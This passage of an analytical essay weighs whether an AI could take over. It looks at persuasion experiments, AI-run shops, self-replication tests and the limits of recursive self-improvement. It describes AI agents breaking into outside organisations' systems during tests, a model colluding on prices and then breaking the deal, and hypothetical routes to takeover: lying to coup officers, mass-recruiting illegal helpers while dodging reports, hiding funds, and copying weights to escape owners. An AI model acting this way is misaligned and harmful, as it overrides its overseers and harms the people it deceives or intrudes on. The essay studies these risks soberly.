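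*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the *Nature* study, in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to Science in Poland, the model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the model supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. The effect was about four times that of traditional political advertising, and roughly a third of it remained a month later. Models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told all the models to keep to the facts.

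The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where about one participant in ten switched their stated vote, one of the researchers told AFP in The Star's *Studies* (2025). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and the effects occurred anyway. But they had also agreed to listen, which most voters have not.

Suppose one voter in ten talks with an AI, and the conversation switches the votes of three in every hundred of them to the AI's candidate. That candidate would gain 0.3 per cent of the vote and the rival would lose as much. This could decide a very close election, but the rival's campaign could use a similar AI and cancel much of the gain.

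### From opinions to costly actions

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so researchers have begun to measure actions too. In the fourth of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the canvassers or the AI.

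In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI might therefore find it easier to mobilise people with an existing grievance than to persuade people to support a cause of its own.

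An AI seeking power would need much more from people than a signature. A bank official who secretly moved money for it, or an army officer who ignored orders, would risk prison. Many such people would have to cooperate for months or years while colleagues, journalists and the police tried to stop them. In the experiments, each conversation lasted only minutes, people risked a few pounds at most, and nobody argued for the other side.

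Opponents could also attack the AI's credibility. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased.

Coordinating people is difficult even for those who already hold high office. The leaders of the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister and the heads of the KGB and the interior ministry. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not attack the Russian parliament. People in a coup tend to join the side they expect to win. An AI could privately tell each officer that the others had agreed to take part, which might persuade enough of them to make it true. But officers also talk to one another, so a few of them could discover and expose the lie.

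### Instructions in the laboratory

An AI with a willing helper would still need that person to do the work properly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting a series of biology tasks without human guidance. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet.

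Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial benefit. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range around this estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, and a figure below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. But people with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

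Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle equipment teaches things that written instructions leave out. The beginners also had to decide what to ask, and the researchers suggest that the beginners may not have known enough to recognise a wrong answer. Forty per cent of the participants with AI access never sent the AI a picture of their work.

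An AI with its own plan could direct the work more actively than in the trial, by watching through a camera, correcting mistakes as they happened and telling the helper what to do next. It could also hire an experienced technician. Much more capable models have come out since the trial. The trial is good evidence that AI advice in 2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it is much weaker evidence about what an AI could do with competent ones.

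### Loyalty and wages

Critics of the takeover stories point out that history's most powerful leaders did not rise mainly through intelligence. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won huge followings through their presence, their speeches and what they had already achieved. An AI that communicates by text or video would find it hard to inspire such devotion. It could use a human front man, but it would depend on him to keep its followers loyal, and he could betray it. Bribes and threats could replace loyalty, though few leaders have relied mainly on them.

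A government could also freeze the AI's money. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia could keep fighting because it still had an army, territory and oil to sell, but an AI with only money would have nothing left.

The usual reply is that people who work for wages don't need to be loyal, or even to know what the work is for. Most workers at Oak Ridge didn't know they were enriching uranium for a bomb. In 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur airport smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they thought they had been hired for a television prank. An AI that divided its project into harmless-looking jobs might find plenty of people to do them, and some AI agents already hire people for small tasks.

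In both cases, however, someone who understood the purpose was close to the work. The army ran Oak Ridge and guarded its secrets, and North Korean agents supplied the poison and met the women in person. An AI would have to manage without such people or recruit a few loyal ones. The need for loyal people also limits the reply about frozen accounts. Officials cannot freeze money unless they know whose it is, so an AI could hide its funds in the name of an ordinary company, but the company would need a human owner, who could keep the money.

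Some people become devoted to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model in August 2025, many users complained, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, but removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. The users' attachment delayed the removal by about six months, but the decision remained with OpenAI, which owned the computers.

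In a more extreme case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in December 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A police officer arrested him before he reached her. Chail had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend, and it had encouraged him. The case suggests that a person can become deeply attached to an AI that has no physical presence or achievements. It does not show that a chatbot can recruit an assassin, because the plan was Chail's own and he was psychotic at the time. An AI would also find it hard to build a reliable organisation out of people as unwell as he was.

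### Friction, politics and rival advisers

Even people who agree to help may not do what the AI wants. Adam Elkus argues in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that takeover stories ignore what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called "friction", the many ways the world frustrates a plan. He thinks other people are its greatest source. Vladimir Putin misjudged Ukraine in 2022 partly because informants, spies and officers told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Elkus also describes how Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. In the same way, many of the strangers an AI tried to manipulate online would cheat it.

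Cheating makes a project more expensive but does not always stop it. Uber, for example, has stayed in business despite cheating. If half of the people an AI hired took the money and did nothing, it could give the same job to five people, and the chance that none of them did it would be about 3 per cent. This assumes that they decide independently and that the AI can check the work remotely. Hiring five people would also create five possible witnesses instead of one.

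Elkus's essay quotes a reply from the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that hackers and scammers have already stolen huge sums and used bribery and blackmail entirely over the internet. They did this with ordinary human intelligence, but they also had bodies and often lived in countries whose police left them alone.

In Understanding AI, Lee doubts that even a superintelligence could steer elections, because he argues that elections and wars are too complex for anyone, however intelligent, to predict well enough to control. He adds that Trump's wealth and fame helped his political career at least as much as raw intelligence did. But a campaign can influence an election without predicting the result, by testing messages and dropping the ones that fail. A superintelligence would probably be very good at this, though it would see an actual election result only once every few years, and its opponents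 would be changing their messages too.

Teslo described her work on clinical trial regulation at a dinner to someone from an AI company, who replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and already beat professional debaters on some tests. She doubts that this would remove the obstacles she writes about. She says builders have known how to make better housing for decades, yet it costs more than ever because political will is lacking. A homeowner who opposes new building nearby may understand every argument for it and still expect to lose money or a pleasant view, which more facts will not necessarily change.

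Her argument works better against the hope that AI will quickly reform medicine than against the fear that AI will take over. Reform needs the agreement of legislatures, officials and companies, whereas an AI seeking power might need only a few dozen people in the right positions. It wouldn't matter much which people they were, because an AI that can hold millions of conversations at once can search for those who will agree. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to do an illegal favour. A human recruiter who approached ten people a day would take almost three years to find one, while an AI that talked to ten million people would find about a thousand.

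A search on that scale would be hard to hide. If one in a thousand of the people the AI approached reported the request, the authorities would receive about ten thousand reports. The AI could reduce this number by starting with innocent conversations, as many fraudsters do, and making the dangerous request only to people who seemed likely to accept. Its success would then depend on how well it judged people and on whether anyone connected the remaining reports.

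People could also ask for advice from the rival AIs that Lee expects them to have. In his view, the contest would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. This advice could especially help against persuasion, because another AI could check claims that participants in the experiments were largely unable to judge as accurate or inaccurate. But it protects only people who think to ask, and someone who already trusts a chatbot as a friend may see no reason to.

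## Whether AI systems now obtain money, computing power and access

Since 2025, researchers have let AI agents run small businesses and have tested whether agents could copy themselves onto new computers. During tests, agents have also broken into other organisations' systems. These cases provide a short record against which to check the acquisition reply. In every case people supplied something at the start, and what they supplied affects how much the result proves.

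### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, received a starting balance and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, supplied the goods and charged the shop an hourly fee for physical work such as restocking.

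Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic's staff, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

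None of these failures came from a lack of resources, since Claudius had premises, stock and willing customers and wasted them. The experiment therefore shows that a model from early 2025 was bad at business. This differs from the critics' claim that a lack of resources would hold back even a brilliant agent.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a web browser and software that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic reported that by December 2025 Claudius had largely stopped having weeks with a loss and had opened shops in New York and London. Better models were only part of the reason, and one of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic also appointed a second AI as chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80 per cent but approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times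 as often as it refused them.

People still approved every purchase, filled the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. Both agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

The customers were also unusually friendly, though some enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system in their newsroom, they talked it into giving away its stock. It started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. An AI trying to earn money from strangers would have to deal with customers like these reporters.

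### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which every model gets the same task and starts with $500. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, negotiates with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and deals with late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, and Epoch AI says even the top models earn only a small fraction of that.

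More capable models have tended to do better, as the acquisition reply predicts. In the summer of 2026, three models played a competitive version against one another, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This result is not directly comparable with the $63,000 because the models faced rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

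Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, is more impressed by AI's performance with the real vending machine and doubts that humans "can do much better" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His view is hard to reconcile with his company's estimate for the simulation, unless the real business is much easier to run.

One vending machine can serve only a limited number of customers, so the benchmark does not test the reply's most important claim, that an AI can keep reinvesting its profits in more copies of itself.

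### Paying people to do physical work

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two larger businesses, the shop Andon Market in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the terms for the shop, and *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives the café's early results. The later figures come from an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) and from *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

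| | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Luna, based on Claude | Mona, based on Google's Gemini |
| Task | open and run a profitable shop | run a profitable café |
| Money at the start | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| Other help | a lease at $7,500 a month, a company card, help with permits | staff to prepare and serve the food, supervision by Andon Labs |
| Result | $60,000 left in September 2026 | $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent by May; fewer than ten purchases on most days in November |

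The agents hired people. Luna found painters through the review site Yelp, told them by phone what to do, paid them and left a review, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, citing Bloomberg. It also interviewed applicants and chose two shop workers. Mona advertised for baristas on LinkedIn, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. These cases counter the objection that a program without a body cannot get physical work done.

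But the agents relied on Andon Labs for legal standing. The company formally employs the shop workers and guarantees their pay. Its founders signed the lease, and Petersson told Business Insider that Luna sometimes struggled with permits (SFist, 2026). In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

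The workers also made up for many of the agents' mistakes. One of Luna's clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store". Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs attributed these purchases to a limit on how much text Mona could process at once, which left it without a record of its earlier orders.

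Reports of how much Luna has lost seem to conflict. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* cites the *New York Times* and says Luna was "down $62,000" after four months, which would have left $38,000. SFGate found $60,000 left about a month later, so the balance may have fallen to $62,000 rather than by that amount. If Luna's money pays the rent, five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the roughly $40,000 it had lost by then. An AI that wanted to make money would probably choose something other than a gift shop on an expensive street, so these losses are weak evidence of how much an agent could earn online.

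The cost of running the agents is a more general problem. On many days, Mona's computing costs at least as much as the café takes in, before bread, wages and other expenses. The copy clan described earlier could grow because each copy earned twice what it cost to run. If each copy costs more than it earns, adding copies increases the loss. Cheaper computing or a better agent could reverse this. On present results, though, neither business could pay for its own AI for long without Andon Labs' money.

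### Gifts and donations

The largest sum linked to an AI agent came from admirers. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts jokes and strange prophecies on the social network X. A stranger then created a cryptocurrency based on one of the chatbot's jokes, and people sent the chatbot some of the coins. Within months, its holdings were worth more than a million dollars on paper. The chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the money.

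In the AI Village, an experiment by the nonprofit Sage, several agents spent about a month in spring 2025 raising money for charity and collected roughly $2,000. Sage supplied their computers and internet access, and the public could watch and give advice.

Both cases support the claim that an AI can get money by attracting attention, without a product or a shop. But novelty probably explains much of the generosity, and it would wear off if thousands of agents asked for money. This route is also unpredictable, since most amusing chatbots never receive $50,000 as Truth Terminal did.

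### Copying themselves onto other computers

To escape its owner's control, an AI would need to run somewhere else. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the necessary abilities with a set of tests called RepliBench. According to AISI, a model would have to get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install itself on a new computer, obtain money or computing power, and keep the copy running.

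AI models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). This is the clearest available sign that abilities useful for acquiring resources have grown as models have improved. However, AISI notes that the models succeeded "only in controlled, simplified environments".

The 60 per cent is also a success rate on separate tasks, not the chance that a model would complete the whole process. If a model had to pass four stages in a row, with an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it would succeed about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). A model that could retry a failed stage would do better, unless the failure alerted someone.

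Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI considered models unlikely to succeed at copying themselves under real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources. When AISI introduced its tests of this ability in April 2025, models also had difficulty with identity checks. AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without instructions.

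The remaining weaknesses are in the two things critics say an AI would lack, which are a place to run and a way to pay for it. But much more capable models have appeared since, so these results probably understate what the best models could do in late 2026.

### Access that nobody granted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. It thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

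On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that its staff or partners had set up wrongly. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported the disclosure and said the tests dated back to April.

These agents gained access to real organisations that had not agreed to it, which strongly supports one part of the acquisition reply and weakens the view that an AI must wait for people to give it permission. In both cases, though, the developers had built the tests, supplied the agents and paid for the computers they ran on, so they could stop the agents. An agent that can enter someone else's system also may not be able to rely on it for resources, since it would have to keep using the system after the owners had started looking for the intruder.

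The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. An agent seeking its own money or computers would have had about a week to look for them. This delay matters to Lee's argument that governments and companies resist a rogue AI while it is still weak, because they can do so only if they know it is there.

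### Access that people hand over

People deliberately gave AI agents most of the access they have today. According to MIRI's essay on voluntary handover, safety researchers once argued about how strictly developers would isolate a powerful AI. Some imagined a machine that could exchange text only with a few trusted staff. Developers instead let their models write and run code, often with little supervision, and customers connected the models to databases and other tools.

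A company may let an agent read its files but not spend its money. Some owners, however, now give agents almost complete control. In September 2026, Andon Labs released Pion, an agent that people can put in charge of a whole business, including its email, phone, banking and computers. Others let agents spend only small sums. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded goods for employees. One employee let an agent buy itself something for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

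MIRI's writer argues that each new system quickly becomes too important to remove, but the essay also points out that AI makes it easier for companies to switch programs. If so, an owner who distrusts an agent could easily replace it with a rival's, and agents would be easier to remove than the software they replaced. This would protect people much less if the rival agents had similar faults or cooperated with one another.

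The acquisition reply has its best support on access, because people hand it over to AI systems, and the hacking cases show that agents can sometimes get in without consent. The record on money so far favours the critics, because the businesses with premises and staff lost money even with generous help. Evidence on computing power is mixed, since models have become much better at the separate steps of copying themselves but have not been shown to do without an owner's computers. The critics' position would be much weaker if one agent combined these abilities and paid its own running costs for months on machines that its developer could not switch off.

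## Whether AI research itself is limited by experiments

An AI that redesigned itself would not need a shop, a hired helper or a bacterial culture, because it could write new code, train a better model and pass the work on to that model inside a data centre. But AI research also involves experiments. To learn whether a new training method works, researchers usually train one model with it and one without it, then compare the two. A large comparison can occupy thousands of expensive chips for weeks. If a shortage of experiments holds back even this research, the critique of thinkism applies to research on things that aren't physical. Otherwise, an AI might become far more intelligent before it needed anything from the outside world.

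Experiments use most of the computing power that goes into developing AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and models it never released.

### How well thinking can replace computing power

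Economists can treat AI research as a process with two inputs. One is computing power for experiments, *K*, and the other is cognitive labour, *L*, the thinking that people or AIs do. A standard formula for the resulting research output, *Y*, is:

*Y* = (*aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ)^(1/*r*)

Here *a* is the weight given to computing power, and *r* determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one sets a ceiling on output. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

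Suppose *a* is 0.5 and computing power stays at 1 while AIs multiply the amount of thinking. Output then depends on the elasticity as follows:

| Cognitive labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times as much thinking raises output from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of thinking raises it above 2. Amdahl's law gives the same figures for a project that is half thinking and half experiments. At an elasticity of 2, the same hundredfold increase raises output to about 30.

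An elasticity below 1 always puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling may be very high. At 0.9, the same formula allows output to rise to 512. To argue that AI research will stall soon, a critic has to show that the elasticity is *well* below 1.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computing leads companies to use 2 per cent more of it per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make thinking a good substitute for computing power.

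Whitfill and Wu's second estimate accounts for the growth in model size. The best models of 2024 were far larger than those of 2014, so an experiment on a model of nearly that size used far more computing. When they counted how many such experiments a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10. Their theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

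Which estimate is right largely determines whether AI could keep accelerating its own development on a fixed stock of chips. It could if the elasticity is above 1 and discoveries do not become harder too quickly. With an elasticity below 1, progress would explode only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have set off the explosion alone, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

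The data, 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, cannot show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's total. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but they could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the years. The assumption also implies that the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. They say the first approach indicated substitutes in every check they tried, but the elasticity was 0.89 in one check that used a different price for computing. Both are among Cunningham's co-authors, who now describe the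 findings as inconclusive.

The data are also about human researchers, so they may not apply to a mind much better than ours at choosing experiments. Such a mind might replace more computing power than any number of additional people could.

### Making each experiment cheaper

Defenders of the intelligence explosion reply that better ideas make experiments more efficient. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, considers two obstacles in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of AI may take months to train. Forethought expects both to slow progress but finds plausible ways round them, since better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient in the past.

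According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A test that took a week in 2019 would take about 14 minutes in 2026. Kelly could not have expected a similar speedup for a test on living cells.

But few people in 2026 need to know how to build a better GPT-2. Whitfill and Wu point out that a more efficient algorithm reduces the computing needed for experiments and final training runs by the same proportion. If a company uses the saving to train a more capable model on all its chips, an experiment close to full size still takes the same share of its computing.

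An AI could avoid this by learning more from small experiments. If researchers can reliably predict how a method will work at full size from a model that uses a thousandth of the computing, they can run a thousand small experiments with the computing needed for one large one. People already extrapolate in this way, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at it. Whitfill and Wu treat skill at extrapolation as fixed, so even their pessimistic estimate does not rule out such an improvement. The danger is that extrapolation can fail, as it did with Langley's aeroplane, whose design worked as a small model but not at full size. An AI would still need some large experiments to check its extrapolations, though perhaps far fewer than people run now.

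Bob McGrew, who led research at OpenAI in 2024, thinks there is a limit to what better choices can achieve. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) reports his interview with the podcast No Priors. McGrew describes a popular argument that automating 90 per cent of researchers' work would speed up progress ten times, and automating 99 per cent a hundred times. This is Amdahl's law with human labour as the only bottleneck. McGrew says the argument is wrong because OpenAI's bottleneck in 2024 was already a shortage of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, along with their location and the networks between them.

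McGrew estimates that AI companies now make about 35 per cent of the discoveries their GPUs would allow, and that fully automated research might raise this to 90 per cent. The same chips would then produce about 2.6 times as many discoveries. He compares this to the advance from GPT-4o to models such as o3, which reason at length before they answer. Going from 90 to 99 per cent would add only a tenth more discoveries, so he expects one large jump followed by another wait for hardware.

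These percentages are rough guesses, and the argument also works only if the optimum stays fixed. Some kinds of efficiency do have a fixed limit. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed. But the 700-fold saving since 2019 came largely from finding methods that needed less computation, which raised the limit on what anyone could get from a chip. McGrew's argument is therefore convincing about waste in the use of existing methods, but less so about an AI that keeps discovering new ones.

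### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

Each discovery may also leave harder problems behind. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, whose figures on chips Mukunda cites, found the same pattern in farming, medicine and other fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated that the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate. For AI research to accelerate without extra chips or staff, AIs would have to improve as researchers faster than the remaining problems got harder.

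Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much AI must raise research productivity for its own progress to sustain itself. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have each roughly tripled annually. On that record, the next threefold gain in efficiency will arrive as quickly as the last only if research effort triples again. They estimate that a threefold gain in efficiency raises AI capability by about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if those 7 points triple research productivity, which requires each point to raise it by roughly 15 per cent.

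More formally, three numbers must multiply to more than 1:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which is about 1
- the proportional rise in research productivity for each point on the index
- the number of points gained for a given proportional rise in efficiency, which is about 6.5

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the second number has been about 0.09 since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. While the product stays below 1, progress slows unless companies keep adding chips, researchers or other inputs. They say the second number seems to be rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

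Their figure of 9 per cent relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which can be badly wrong. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws on the same model but is much more sceptical. He thinks the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9 per cent to 15 would take less than a doubling. Such different results from one model suggest that nobody yet knows the inputs well. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

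Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought are more optimistic about the loop. In 2025, they gave odds of about 60 per cent that an intelligence explosion in software would compress three years of AI progress into one. This does not necessarily conflict with the figure of 9 per cent, because Davidson and Houlden were asking what happens after AI has fully automated its own research, while Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect of AIs that mostly assist people. Three years of progress in one would also be far slower than Bostrom's scenario, which takes weeks or hours.

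Acceleration might begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce "growth spurts". Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing for that process to nothing, training will still need half as much as before. Progress would be rapid while the first process improved, but it would then stall unless AI learned to improve the second.

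### What the companies report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. The companies choose what to measure and have commercial reasons to appear both advanced and careful, so the figures warrant caution.

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. It also warned that AI research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep up with the company's measures of activity.

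Two months later, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave success rates for agents working on their own. OpenAI's estimate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

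Agents' working time grew much faster than their success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May. Yet *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Epoch's figure for the best models since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so if the two are comparable, progress is only about 17 per cent faster. This fits the view that something other than labour is scarce, or that problems are becoming harder. But many results of this autumn's research have not yet reached a finished model, so the index may not show their effect until next year.

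METR may have found a larger acceleration. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an interview segment on why revenue growth is slowing if METR says AI progress has doubled.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its people. Staff therefore seem to think that computing power is not their only limit and that agents can replace some of it, perhaps by making better use of the rest. But they would give up a smaller share of it than of their colleagues, which suggests that they value computing power highly. Both questions were hypothetical.

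Anthropic's figures have similar weaknesses. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive, and the amount of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But the amount of code can grow without any improvement in the resulting models.

### Judgement as a bottleneck

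An AI that could write all the code and run all the experiments would still have to decide which experiments were worth running. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two good papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not have found the answers in their training data. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

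Two papers are a very small sample, and human researchers usually have much longer than six days. Still, the agents were able to run experiments, and they seem to have failed because they lacked judgement about what to try and what the results meant. This counts against the claim that present agents can take over AI research, but gives little support to the critique, because judgement is part of intelligence. A more intelligent agent might have answered the questions with the same budget. However, human researchers develop judgement partly by running experiments and seeing their ideas fail, and an AI might need to do the same.

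OpenAI's account of its recent models also suggests that people supply most of the judgement. Its researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with important insights. Another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Some researchers complained that agents lack "research taste", but one had no confidence that humans would stay better at generating ideas for long.

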